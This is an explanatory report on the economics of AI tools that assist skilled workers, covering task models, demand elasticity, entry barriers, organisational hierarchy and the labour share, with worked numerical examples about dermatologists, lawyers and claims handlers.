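# When AI assists skilled workers: effects on pay, bargaining power and the distribution of wages

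## What it means for AI to assist a worker, and how pay is set

AI assistance at work means that a person uses an AI tool for part of a job and does the rest themselves. Doctors use such tools to read images, lawyers to draft contracts, and programmers to write code. The tools often raise what each person produces, but economists disagree about whether they also raise what each person earns.

Suppose a dermatologist who works for a hospital sees 20 patients a day. The hospital buys a diagnostic tool, and she now sees 28, a rise of 40%. The hospital could use the money from the eight extra consultations to raise her salary, or keep it as profit. Patients and insurers could benefit instead if competition between hospitals pushes down the price of a consultation. Or the tool's supplier could charge a licence fee that takes up most of the gain. The split depends on how many other people can now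 do what she does, how many more consultations patients want, and how easily she and the hospital could manage without each other.

### Tasks, automation and augmentation

A task is one unit of work within a job, such as examining a mole or writing up a consultation. Economists break jobs into tasks because a tool usually takes over some of them and leaves the rest. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) noted that reading mammograms is one of 27 tasks that an American database lists for radiologists; another is comforting a worried patient. In 2018 he and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most of them, but could not do all of the tasks in any. AI can do far more now than it could in 2018. But wherever a tool takes over only part of a job, the worker stays, and someone has to set the pay for the remaining work.

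Automation means that a machine performs a task a person used to perform, while augmentation means that a tool makes a person more productive at a task they still perform. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) illustrates the difference with electricians. An electric cable stripper speeds up an electrician who still installs the cable, whereas a cable-laying robot does the installing. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) adds simplification, in which a tool lowers the skill a task requires.

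Researchers define augmentation differently. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) classifies tasks by the likely effect of technology in a given country, using the categories substitute, augment, both or unclear. Its coding rules count a tool as augmenting only if it reduces the human labour that the task needs, and they exclude generic boosts to productivity. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, augmentation is a boost to human productivity in a task. The same tool could therefore count as augmentation in one study but not in the other.

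### The dispute over the Turing Trap

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing machine intelligence by whether a machine's answers could pass for a human's. Brynjolfsson thinks too much AI research has taken imitation as its goal. A machine that copies what people already do is a substitute for them, so an employer who owns one needs them less and they lose bargaining power. If the machine is instead a complement, letting people do something new, they remain indispensable and can insist on a share of the value. Jet engines, for instance, greatly raised the number of passenger-miles per pilot-hour, and demand for air travel grew so much that the number of pilots also rose.

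The trap in his title is political as well as economic, because people whose work no longer matters to production would depend on whoever controls the machines and have little power to change that. He argues that present incentives encourage this outcome. Managers find it easier to slot a machine into an existing process than to redesign the process. In 2021, the top US federal tax rate was 37% on labour income, compared with 20% on long-term capital gains.

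Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) wrote in *The Turing Transformation* that "one person's automation can be another's augmentation". One of their examples is medical diagnosis, a rare skill that doctors train for years to acquire and perhaps the main thing that sets them apart from other medical staff. A tool that diagnoses skin disease automates the dermatologist's most valuable task. Nurses who are good at looking after patients but cannot diagnose can use the same tool to take on a larger job. The United States had about 760,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons in 2021 and about 3 million for registered nurses, so the people who might gain outnumber those who might lose.

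Their model shows what this depends on. A service needs two tasks in equal amounts, diagnosis and care. Everyone can provide care, but only specialists can diagnose well enough to be worth hiring, so before the tool arrives hospitals hire specialists and have each of them do both. Some invented numbers that satisfy the model's conditions make the result visible:

- There are two nurses for every specialist. A specialist working alone produces output worth 1 a day, and earns somewhere between 0.6 and 1 depending on how scarce specialists are. A nurse earns 0.6 in other work.
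- With the tool diagnosing, anyone can spend the whole day on care and could in principle produce 2. Dividing the job between person and machine wastes 40% of that, which leaves 1.2. The tool's price takes 30% of what is left.
- The remainder is 0.84. If hospitals compete for staff, specialists and nurses alike earn 0.84.

The nurse gains 0.24 a day, while a specialist who was earning close to 1 loses almost 0.16. Without the nurses, adopting the same tool at the same price could only lower total pay, which is the case Brynjolfsson fears. If the tool's supplier can raise its price to 50% of output, everyone earns 0.6, which is what the nurse earned before the tool. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether owners of AI will have the market power to do this.

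They also argue that augmentation can harm some workers. Computers and the internet mostly did things that people could not do, which makes them augmenting tools in the sense that the technology writer John Markoff popularised. Both helped well-educated workers most, and computers displaced many bookkeepers and clerical workers. *Do we want less automation?* (2023), which the three published a few months earlier, made the core of this argument, that automation and augmentation "are not polar opposites". Brynjolfsson had already conceded part of this, writing that most technologies have elements of both and that much depends on how firms deploy them.

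The debate resumed in 2026, when Acemoglu and colleagues sorted technologies into five types and found that only one, technology that creates new tasks for people, is unambiguously good for workers. They accept that a tool like the nurse's can raise the earning power of newcomers, but they don't call it "pro-worker" because it can also reduce the scarcity value of people who already did the task. Gans, one of the Toronto three, objected that this definition requires a tool both to spread capability and to make expertise more valuable. He argued that these goals conflict because expertise (the ability to do specialised tasks that few other workers can do) commands a price because it is scarce. He noted that mass schooling reduced the premium for being able to read, yet nobody calls it bad for workers.

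A harsher criticism came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. In *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), ITIF argues that technology should be judged by the gain to society, not by the wage of one occupation. If fewer electricians can install the same amount of cable, it reasons, the rest can produce something else. It cites official US figures showing that about 66% of workers who had lost a job they had held for at least three years were back in work, and that most of those in full-time jobs earned at least as much as before. But these figures cover job losses of every kind and have little bearing on a dermatologist who keeps her job but loses her wage premium.

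The economists agree about the mechanism more than their tone suggests. They disagree about whose gains to count and whether governments can steer invention. Anyone using "automation" or "augmentation" to discuss pay needs to say which worker they mean, because the dermatologist and the nurse would classify the same software differently.

### Two accounts of pay

The older account explains pay by the supply of and demand for a kind of labour. *Who Set Your Wage?* (Card, 2022) traces the textbook version to John Hicks in 1932. In that version, many employers compete for the same workers, none of them chooses the wage, and the wage settles at what one more worker adds to revenue. If every hospital buys the diagnostic tool, dermatologists can supply 40% more consultations, and their pay depends on the price of those consultations. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that wages fall when the price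 falls faster than output rises, even though the tool has replaced nobody.

Suppose instead that only one hospital buys the tool. In the textbook account, her salary does not change, because the hospital can still hire dermatologists at the going rate. In practice, employers share a little of their productivity gains with workers. Card reports that firms with 10% higher productivity typically pay 0.5 to 1.5% more. If that relation held for a 40% increase, which is a large extrapolation, her salary would rise by 2 to 6%.

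The sharing is small, but it points to the other account, in which worker and employer divide a surplus. The surplus is what they produce together beyond what each could get without the other. Three things determine how they divide it, and together these make up the worker's bargaining position.

Her outside option is what she would get by leaving her current employer. Kline (2025), in *Labor Market Monopsony*, includes the pay and the pleasant or unpleasant features of other jobs, as well as the value of free time. The hospital's fallback is the net value it would still get if she left, perhaps by having a nurse use the tool. Her bargaining share is the fraction of the joint surplus she gets.

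A tool can change any of these without changing how well she works. Her outside option improves if she can take the tool to another hospital, and the hospital's fallback improves if the tool lets a nurse cover for her. A tool may affect skilled workers even if nobody uses it. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, adopting the AI would sometimes shrink the total surplus, so nobody adopts it, but skilled workers are still worse off because the employer could adopt it.

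The two accounts overlap, since supply and demand elsewhere largely determine a worker's outside option. Much recent research sits between them and studies monopsony, an employer's power to set wages below the value workers add. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, give three sources of that power: the difficulty of finding other jobs, workers' differing tastes for particular workplaces, and a shortage of rival employers.

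Economists usually measure the gap between what a worker adds to the firm's revenue and her wage as a fraction of the wage, called the markdown. Some, including Kline, divide the gap by what the worker adds instead, which gives a smaller figure. Card discusses an experiment in Mexico that randomly varied the salaries offered for public-sector jobs. Its results imply that wages are about 20% below what workers add, which is a markdown of about 25% when measured against the wage.

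### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

When people say that AI is good or bad for workers' pay, they may mean a particular worker's wage, wage differences within an occupation, wage differences between occupations, or the labour share, which is the fraction of output that goes to workers. These can move in different directions.

Suppose the hospital gives the dermatologist a 10% rise. If she used to bring in 100 and be paid 60, she now brings in 140 and is paid 66. Her wage has gone up, but the labour share of her work has fallen from 60% to 47%. An article could accurately use her as an example of either rising salaries or workers losing out.

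Within dermatology, the tool may help a newly qualified doctor more than a veteran. If it does, and pay follows performance, their salaries move closer together, which economists call wage compression. The term applies whether the junior's pay rises or the senior's falls. The pay gap between dermatologists and nurses is separate. In the invented example above, it closed completely because nurses' pay rose and dermatologists' pay fell.

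Althoff and Reichardt show how much these measures can diverge. In their scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio between high pay (the 90th percentile) and low pay (the 10th) falls by 24%. When they add the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for lower-skill workers, the ratio still falls by 15%, but average wages rise by only 0.3%. A forecast of lower inequality therefore doesn't imply that pay will rise much. The occupations that gain the most jobs in their model are also often the ones whose relative wages fall most, partly because easier work attracts people who earn less. This can lower an occupation's average pay even if nobody already in it takes a pay cut.

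Acemoglu and colleagues report that the labour share fell from 74% to 46% in US manufacturing between 1981 and 2016, but only from 58% to 52% in national income.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models can trace a change through the whole economy, including prices and people's choice of occupation, which no experiment can do, but their results are only as reliable as their inputs. Althoff and Reichardt used language models to rate what AI could do to each task, so their 28% figure is an estimate that depends on those ratings, not a measurement.

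The history of occupations shows what happened to real wages over periods long enough for people to retrain or leave. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how demand for weavers rose at first, when machines made yarn cheap. Factories then mechanised weaving too, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century. Looking only at the first stage would have led to the wrong conclusion about how mechanisation affected weavers. How closely AI follows such precedents is a matter of judgement.

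In a trial, some workers get the tool and others do not, ideally at random. This provides the best evidence that the tool itself changed workers' performance. But trials usually end before anyone renegotiates a salary, and they cannot show what happens to prices once every competitor has the same tool.

Payroll data and job advertisements record pay but rarely who uses AI, so researchers compare occupations by exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, or that people already use it for. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, compared US occupations near the top and bottom of the exposure scale. Greater exposure was associated with a 4.9% decline in wages in official statistics and no detectable change in employment. The decline in starting wages, measured in a different dataset, was 10.8%. The difference may be partly because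 new hires negotiate now, while most employees agreed their salaries earlier.

Adoption records address the question more directly because they identify the firms or workers that actually use the tools. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a growing firm may buy AI and raise pay for the same reason.

Self-employed professionals charge fees rather than earn salaries, and fees can change with every job. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) treats online freelance platforms as useful for studying short-run effects. These effects may not apply to employees, whose contracts delay both losses and gains.

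Negotiated agreements record what workers asked for and what employers were willing to sign, so they are better evidence of bargaining position than of productivity. Only later pay records can show what a clause was worth.

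## Task models: when assistance raises a wage and when it lowers it

Most economists who try to predict how AI will affect wages use a task model, which describes production as a set of tasks that firms assign to people or to machines. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the version that many others now build on. It deals most directly with machines that replace people, such as welding robots, and needs some extra steps to cover tools that assist people.

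### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

In the model, each task goes to whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply. Workers as a whole receive the labour share of what they and the machines produce, so:

average wage = labour share × output per worker

By definition, the wage equals output per worker times labor's share of output. This is useful because automation pushes the two terms in opposite directions. Suppose a firm's work consists of ten tasks that each account for a tenth of the value of its output. People do eight of them and machines do two. If output per worker is 100, the wage is 80.

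Now a machine takes over one of the eight tasks. The labour share falls to 70%, which economists call the displacement effect. Output per worker also rises, because the firm bought the machine for being cheaper, and this is the productivity effect. If output per worker rises to 105, the wage falls to 73.5. If it rises to 120, the wage rises to 84. The wage goes up only if output per worker grows by more than about 14%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it displaces people but does little for productivity.

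Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, added an opposing force, which is that technology also creates tasks in which people have the advantage. These new tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour. If the firm above adds an eleventh task that only people can do, people again do eight tasks, now out of eleven, and the labour share rises to about 73%. If output per worker also rises from 105 to 108, the wage recovers from 73.5 to 78.5. Data science is a real example. Acemoglu and colleagues report in their paper on pro-worker AI that US statistical agencies first recognised the occupation in 2018, and that by 2024 it had 246,000 workers with median earnings of $113,000.

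In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) tested the model on 500 groups of US workers, defined by characteristics such as education, age and gender, using data from 1980 to 2016, before language models arrived. A group's wage fell by 12% relative to other groups when it lost 10% of its tasks to automation, and rose by 8.5% when it gained 10% more new tasks. Together, these two forces account for 67% to 84% of the differences in wage growth between groups. Because the comparison uses relative wages, it leaves out any productivity gain that raised everyone's pay equally, so a group whose wage fell by 12% relative to others could still be better off than before.

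People who lose tasks look for other work, which spreads the wage losses. A paralegal who no longer searches documents may compete for other office work and push down pay there. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo call these ripple effects, and they are one reason wages can change in occupations where no one uses AI tools.

### When a tool only makes people faster

A tool can lower a professional's real wage without displacing her from any of her tasks. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo warn that this can happen when demand for the tasks is inelastic, meaning that clients buy little more when the price falls. For this reason they object to using "augmenting technology" as a catchphrase for everything that works alongside people.

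If lawyers spend 40% of their time drafting and a tool halves drafting time, the same work takes 80% of the time it used to, so output per hour rises by 25%. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to turn time saved on tasks into productivity gains for whole occupations.

What happens to pay if every lawyer gets the tool? Let *a* be the factor by which output per lawyer rises. Let *w*, *p*, *L* and *Q* be the wage, the price of legal work, the number of lawyers and total output, each as a ratio of its new value to its old one. Four relations determine the result:

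1. Output is the number of lawyers times what each produces: ln Q = ln a + ln L.
2. Clients buy e% more when the price falls by 1%: ln Q = −e × ln p.
3. Lawyers receive the value of what they produce: ln w = ln p + ln a.
4. The number of lawyers rises by s% when the wage rises by 1%: ln L = s × ln w.

The first two both describe output, so they must be equal. Replacing ln L with s × ln w, and ln p with ln w − ln a, gives:

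ln a + s × ln w = −e × (ln w − ln a)

Collecting the wage terms on one side gives the formula:

ln w = ((e − 1) / (e + s)) × ln a

The wage rises if and only if e is above 1. When e is below 1, a lower price reduces clients' total spending on legal work, so there is less money to pay lawyers.

With a = 1.25, s = 1 and e = 0.5, the price falls by 26% but clients buy only 16% more. The wage and the number of lawyers both fall by about 7%. If the lawyers are equally productive but e = 2, the price falls by 14%, clients buy 35% more and the wage rises by about 8%.

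The supply elasticity s affects the size of the change but not its direction:

| Demand elasticity | Number of workers fixed (s = 0) | s = 1 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5 | −20% | −7% | −2% |
| e = 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| e = 2 | +12% | +8% | +4% |

Specialists who trained for a decade can't easily move to other work, and nobody can quickly join them. For the first few years they are close to the s = 0 column, so they have more to gain or lose than people in occupations that are easy to enter and leave.

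So far the tool has been free. If its supplier takes a fraction f of revenue, the wage changes by:

ln w = ((e − 1) × ln a + e × ln(1 − f)) / (e + s)

With e = 2 and s = 1, a fee of 10% of revenue cuts the wage gain from 8% to 0.4%. Each lawyer would still want the tool, because at the old price of legal work they would earn 12.5% more after the fee. But once everyone has it, the price falls by 11%, and nearly all the benefit goes to clients and the tool's supplier.

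Economists don't agree on the value of e. Althoff and Reichardt cite estimates close to 1 for how readily buyers switch between the output of different occupations. At that value, speeding up one occupation's work barely changes its relative pay. Hosseini and Lichtinger assume e is above 1, so in their model faster work raises an occupation's wage unless something else offsets it. They note that estimates for substitution between skilled and unskilled labour typically fall between 1.4 and 2. None of these figures measures how many more contracts or skin checks people would buy at a lower price, which is what a particular lawyer or dermatologist would need to know.

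The formula also covers only one occupation and holds the rest of the economy fixed. If every occupation gets a similar tool, other prices fall too, and each dollar of a lawyer's lower fees buys more. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, estimate that language models could raise real income by about 8.7%, with real wages rising in every occupation. In their model, an occupation's relative pay depends on whether AI replaces its workers' input faster than cheaper output attracts new demand. These differences are smaller when workers can easily change occupations. Administrative staff and scientific technicians gain least. The estimate takes productivity gains from an experiment with management consultants and scales them to other jobs according to their exposure to AI, which Carpena and Galle acknowledge is a strong assumption.

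### When a tool lets more people do the job

Simplification, the third kind of change in Althoff and Reichardt's model, lowers the skill a task requires. A worker whose skill falls short of the requirement is less productive at the task, and the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall. Simplification reduces that penalty but doesn't help workers who already met the requirement.

Suppose a junior lawyer's skill is two points below what a task requires, so she works at 67% of the speed she would reach if she met the requirement. A tool that lowers the requirement by one point would bring her to 90%, a gain of 35%. A partner who already meets the requirement would gain nothing. Several trials have found larger gains for weaker workers, although Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, questions whether that means less inequality.

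The same tool may qualify people who could not have done the job at all. To include them in the formula, let n be the log increase in the number of people willing to do the job at the old wage. The fourth relation becomes ln L = s × ln w + n, and the result is:

ln w = ((e − 1) × ln a − n) / (e + s)

Hosseini and Lichtinger derive an equation of this form and describe it as a race between productivity and scarcity. They calculate the entry term from the number of newly qualified people, the share of them who would take the job and the size of the existing workforce.

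In the case where lawyers' pay rose 8%, newcomers equal to 10% of the profession would cut the gain to 4%, and newcomers equal to 25% would eliminate it. In the case where pay fell 7%, newcomers equal to 10% would deepen the loss to 13%. An occupation can therefore become more productive, face strong demand and still see no rise in pay. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point with an imaginary tool that lets "any kid with a screwdriver" maintain an aircraft. They expect certified mechanics, whose median pay was $79,000 in 2024, would earn less even if airlines hired more of them.

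In the June 2026 version of their paper, Althoff and Reichardt predict that moderate AI progress would raise average wages across the economy by 28% and reduce the ratio of high to low pay by 24%. The ratio would fall by 13% if progress were slow and by 33% if it were rapid. In the moderate scenario, augmentation alone raises average wages by 22% and automation alone raises them by 8%. Simplification lowers them by 3%, because in the model people learn by doing tasks that are slightly too hard for them, and they learn less from easier ones. But simplification accounts for the whole reduction in inequality, and without it inequality would rise slightly.

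Augmentation raises average wages substantially here, even though the demand elasticity is near 1. At that elasticity, faster work has little effect on an occupation's pay relative to others, but everyone can buy more because output has risen everywhere.

The 28% average is uncertain. Althoff and Reichardt's November 2025 version put it at 24% and found that mathematical skill was the only kind that rose in value. In the newer version its value falls, though by less than that of verbal skill. The biggest uncertainty is the cost of adopting AI, which reduces the average gain to almost nothing. Althoff and Reichardt put this cost at between 22% and 28% of a worker's output, highest for those who learn most slowly. They inferred it from surveys of who used AI at work in 2024, so it probably overstates the cost for workers today.

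They offer radiologists as a check on the model. Between 2016 and 2024, US employment of radiologists grew by 23%, compared with 10% for all occupations, while their wages grew by 30%, compared with 37% for all occupations. The model predicts this pattern of more jobs and slower pay growth when AI simplifies the work. But radiologists still need a medical degree and years of specialist training, so AI probably hadn't let many less qualified people into the profession by 2024. An ageing population or changes in what insurers pay might explain the figures just as well.

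Hosseini and Lichtinger start from a similar idea and reach a different conclusion about inequality. They used a language model to rate the expertise needed for 19,265 tasks in 923 US occupations, with and without an AI assistant. Productivity gains were larger in occupations that need more expertise. The number of newly qualified people also rose with expertise, but dropped sharply near the top, because few workers are close to qualifying for the most demanding jobs even after AI lowers the bar. In their simulation:

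- wages rise sharply in the most expert occupations, which gain productivity and face little new competition;
- occupations in the upper middle gain productivity but lose much of their scarcity;
- wages rise a little at the bottom because some workers leave for better jobs.

On balance, inequality between occupations increases. Lower entry barriers would reduce it by about 9% in the long run if they were the only change, and roughly 80% of that reduction would happen within nine years.

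The two teams' results differ partly because of the demand elasticity. Higher productivity in expert occupations raises their relative pay only a little if the elasticity is near 1, but a lot if it is well above 1. Hosseini and Lichtinger also leave out pay differences within occupations, which simplification narrows in Althoff and Reichardt's model. Both teams rely on a language model's judgement of how much easier AI makes a task, which Hosseini and Lichtinger admit is difficult to validate. Neither result is strong enough to show whether inequality will rise or fall, but both suggest that upper-middle professions are more vulnerable to newcomers than their productivity gains would indicate.

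Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, study the related question of whether automating some tasks leaves a job needing more expertise or less.

### How workers crowd into tasks

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, present two models in which AI gives people better tools but automates nothing. Inequality can still change, because the tools affect which tasks people can do and therefore where they work.

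In the first model, using AI takes special expertise that only some workers have. Better AI extends the range of tasks in which that expertise is useful. If few people have it, they get most of the benefit. With more such workers, productivity rises more and inequality rises less.

In the second model, which concerns ordinary skills, workers choose among the tasks they can do based on what each pays. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl find that productivity depends heavily on tasks with few workers, because these limit the rest of the work, whereas inequality depends on how many people concentrate in a few tasks.

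A hypothetical law firm shows why these are different. Eight people review documents, two negotiate and two appear in court. The firm's output is proportional to the cube root of the product of the three headcounts, and each task earns a third of the revenue. If revenue is 2,400, each reviewer earns 100 and each negotiator or litigator earns 400.

| | Reviewers | Negotiators | Litigators | Revenue | Pay of a reviewer | Pay of a litigator |
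|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2,400 | 100 | 400 |
| A tool enables two reviewers to negotiate | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2,747 | 153 | 458 |
| A tool enables four newcomers to review | 12 | 2 | 2 | 2,747 | 76 | 458 |

Both tools raise revenue by 14%. The first tool moves people out of the crowded reviewing task, so the remaining reviewers earn about 50% more, but the existing negotiators' pay drops from 400 to 229. The second tool makes the crowding worse and cuts reviewers' pay by a quarter. Litigators gain the same amount with either tool, although neither has anything to do with their work.

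Knowing how much each tool raised the firm's revenue is not enough to distinguish these cases. Most measures of exposure are not enough either, because they count the tasks that AI can affect but not the people who could move into those tasks.

### AI that assists and AI that works alone

Agrawal and his co-authors treat workers as individuals choosing tasks, but many professionals work in a hierarchy. Junior lawyers, for example, handle routine cases and take the difficult ones to a partner. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to Luis Garicano's (2000) model of such organisations.

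Everyone in the model has the same amount of time but different knowledge, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A person attempts a problem and solves it if her knowledge exceeds its difficulty. If she fails, she can ask someone who knows more, which takes up the adviser's time. Less knowledgeable people therefore do routine work, and more knowledgeable people specialise in the problems that others can't solve. If answering a question takes half as long as attempting a problem, and juniors can solve half of their problems alone, one adviser can support four juniors. An expert's knowledge is worth more when she advises than when she works alone because she can apply it to many people's problems.

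Ide and Talamàs compare autonomous AI, which can do jobs by itself as well as give advice, with non-autonomous AI, which can only advise. In their model, computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so people are the scarce input.

Solving their equations for one of their illustrative cases shows how much this matters. In this case, knowledge is spread evenly across the population, and a question takes half as long as a job. The "basic" AI has a knowledge level of 0.425, similar to a junior's, and the "advanced" AI has 0.85, similar to an adviser's. A wage of 1 equals the output of someone working alone who could solve every problem.

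| | Wage of the least knowledgeable person | Wage of the most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic AI, works alone | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Basic AI, only advises | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advanced AI, works alone | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI, only advises | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Basic AI that works alone competes with juniors for routine jobs. The best experts switch to supervising AI, so the juniors who remain get help from less able advisers. These juniors' pay falls by a quarter, while the top expert's pay rises by about the same proportion.

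When advanced AI can only advise, a junior with no knowledge can produce as much as the AI knows how to do, 0.85 per job, and she keeps all of it. The AI's computing power has no other use because the AI can't do jobs itself, and since there is more computing power than anyone needs, its price falls to zero. The top expert loses because she now competes with a free adviser. If the same AI could also work alone, its computing power would be valuable, and the junior would have to pay for it.

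In this model, restricting AI to advising makes juniors better off but always lowers total output. The restriction could come from regulation as well as from technical limits. For example, a regulator could require a lawyer to do the work and use AI only for advice, even if the AI could do the work alone.

Trials of AI assistants mostly study tools that advise, so Ide and Talamàs caution against assuming that agents that complete whole assignments will also favour the least experienced workers. Their caution seems right even if one doubts the exact numbers. Their model ranks all knowledge on one scale, though a real system may be better than a partner at recalling case law but worse than a trainee at noticing that a client is upset. The assumption that AI advice is free also depends on competition between suppliers. If one company controlled the AI, it could charge a junior worker for most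 of what she gained.

Ide and Talamàs assume there are more jobs than people and computers to do them, so their model has no unemployment. When they relax this assumption, everyone who knows less than an autonomous AI loses their job.

### A falling labour share with rising wages

When AI can work alone, owners of computing power earn part of the output, so the labour share falls even though total labour income rises. Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that this combination is common. They cite official figures that put the US labour share at 67.8% in 1987 and 58.4% in 2019, and claim that such declines are more likely to raise wages than to lower them.

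Autor and Kausik's argument uses the equation from the ten-task firm. If workers received none of the output, the wage would be zero, so at first a higher labour share raises it. But a higher share also means that people do tasks machines could do more cheaply, and beyond some point the lost output lowers the wage by more than the larger share raises it. They prove that the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on the amount of capital per hour of labour.

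They estimate that the labour share is above this level in all 12 industrialised countries they studied. In the United States, a 1% reduction in the labour share (from 60% to 59.4%, for example) would raise average wages by about 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

This requires a large productivity effect. If output per hour starts at 100 and the labour share at 60%, the wage is 60. For the wage to rise by 2.4% while the share falls to 59.4%, output per hour has to reach 103.4. The ten-task firm needed only about 1.1% more output for each 1% cut in the share to keep its wage steady. "So-so" automation would raise output per hour by far less than 3.4%, and Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo think the productivity gains from automation can be limited. The main disagreement is over the size of these gains, which a theorem about the best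 labour share can't resolve.

Another problem with the estimate is that its most important term, the logarithm of capital per hour, depends on the unit of measurement. The logarithm is 5.3 for 200 dollars but −1.6 for the same amount written as 0.2 thousand dollars. With the same fitted coefficient, counting capital in thousands would reverse the sign of the US result. Refitting the equation might offset some of this, but the 2.4% figure looks much less certain than its narrow error margin implies.

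Even if the estimate is right, it describes only the average wage. Autor and Kausik say that pay could still fall in some sectors and that inequality could rise, since few people own much capital. They also assume competitive markets, in which the labour share falls because of innovation or investment. If the labour share falls because companies have gained market power, they expect wages to fall too.

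### What these models leave out when pay is bargained

In every model described here, competition sets the wage and nobody negotiates it. Workers earn what they add to output, or firms bid against each other until no profit is left. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo allow firms to charge customers more than their costs, and they note that one could extend their wage equations to cover institutions.

The 8% rise for the lawyers in the formula assumed that each received the full value of her work. If a lawyer is an employee whose firm already pays her less than that, the value of her work can rise by 8% while her salary stays the same, and the markdown would grow. The formula would still describe the money available to pay her, but not how much of it she gets.

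The formula also leaves out the lawyer's bargaining position, which a tool can change even when demand, supply and her productivity stay the same. In these models, the tool's owner earns the market price for its use and the lawyer earns the rest, so it doesn't matter whether she or the firm owns it. Ownership does matter when they bargain, because it affects what each would have left if they parted.

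## Which tasks the tool takes over: expertise and four decades of occupational change

In 1980 about 1.6 million Americans worked as bookkeepers and accounting clerks, and about 540,000 as stock and inventory clerks. Computers later took over much of what both groups did all day, such as recording transactions and working out prices. Yet the two occupations went in opposite directions:

| | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980, adjusted for inflation | Hourly pay in 2018 |
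|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% while their number fell by 32%. Inventory clerks had been the better paid of the two, but their pay fell by 13% while their number rose by 175%.

Autor and Thompson, who compiled these figures for *Expertise*, argue that it matters which tasks the machine takes. Counting lost tasks, as in the ten-task firm, cannot explain the difference. Accounting clerks lost mostly easy work, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problems that need training to solve. Inventory clerks lost their hardest work and kept the counting and stocking.

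### A job as a bundle of tasks

In the task models described so far, firms give each task to whoever can do it most cheaply. Autor and Thompson instead treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks that one person must be able to do. Most professionals file their own travel claims, for example, because only the traveller knows what each expense was for.

Their model ranks expertise on a single scale. A worker can do every task up to her level and none above it. If she can't do all the tasks in a job that aren't automated, she produces nothing in that job, so the hardest of those tasks determines who can enter. Every job also includes some generic tasks, such as greeting customers, that anyone can do and machines never take over.

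The same task can be the hard part of one job and the easy part of another. *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson's essay applying the model to AI, gives the example of proofreading, which is a side task for a professor but skilled work for an editorial assistant. A proofreading tool would save the professor time and let more people become editorial assistants.

An invented example shows what happens to pay. At a firm that handles claims for insurers, each claims handler spends a fifth of the day on each of five tasks. From easiest to hardest, these are filing forms, phoning claimants, checking policies, estimating repair costs and settling disputes about fault. A free tool then takes over one task, so each handler can deal with 25% more claims. Insurers buy about 2% more claims handling when the price falls by 1%.

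At first 100 people do this job and earn 100 each. Another 60 people can do everything in the job except settle disputes, and they each earn 70 elsewhere.

| | People in the job | Claims handled | Price per claim | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The tool files the forms | 100 | 125 | 89 | 112 |
| The tool settles the disputes | 160 | 200 | 71 | 88 |

Each handler becomes 25% more productive whether the tool files the forms or settles the disputes. If it files the forms, nobody new qualifies, because a handler still has to settle disputes. If it settles the disputes, the other 60 people can become handlers, and they gain 18 each while the original 100 lose 12 each.

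The number of handlers does not fall in either case, although Autor and Thompson say that losing easy tasks reduces employment. In their formal model, the number stays the same and falls only relative to jobs that have become easier, which attract more people. In their essay, they go further and argue that a job made up of harder work pushes out its less expert workers. Suppose 20 of the 100 handlers can't cope once the easy work has gone. The remaining 80 handle 100 claims, the price returns to 100, and they earn 125 each. This version fits the accounting clerks better, but it requires qualified workers to differ in ability, whereas in the formal model everyone who qualifies for a job is equally productive in it.

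If nobody leaves the job, pay rises only when the demand elasticity is above 1, as in the earlier formula for lawyers. Autor and Thompson assume it is above 1.

In the full model, automation proceeds from easy tasks to hard ones. An occupation's wage keeps rising until machines can do its hardest task, then drops at once to the wage for unskilled work. Years of rising pay alongside better tools therefore don't guarantee that a profession's pay will keep rising. Each step in automation increases total output but leaves some workers worse off.

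### Measuring expertise from the wording of tasks

To test the model, Autor and Thompson scored the difficulty of thousands of tasks using the words in official job descriptions. They reasoned that specialists invent short words for things they discuss often, and that a description written for job-seekers will use such a word only when the plain alternative would be too long. One example is "conduit" in a description of electricians' work.

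The expertise measure uses word frequencies from a guide for educators, which covers 140,000 words found in school and college reading. A word counts as expert if it is rare and mostly appears in one subject. "Elasticity" is used mostly in economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in writing about law, medicine and literature, so it counts for less. A task's score is the average for its words, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks.

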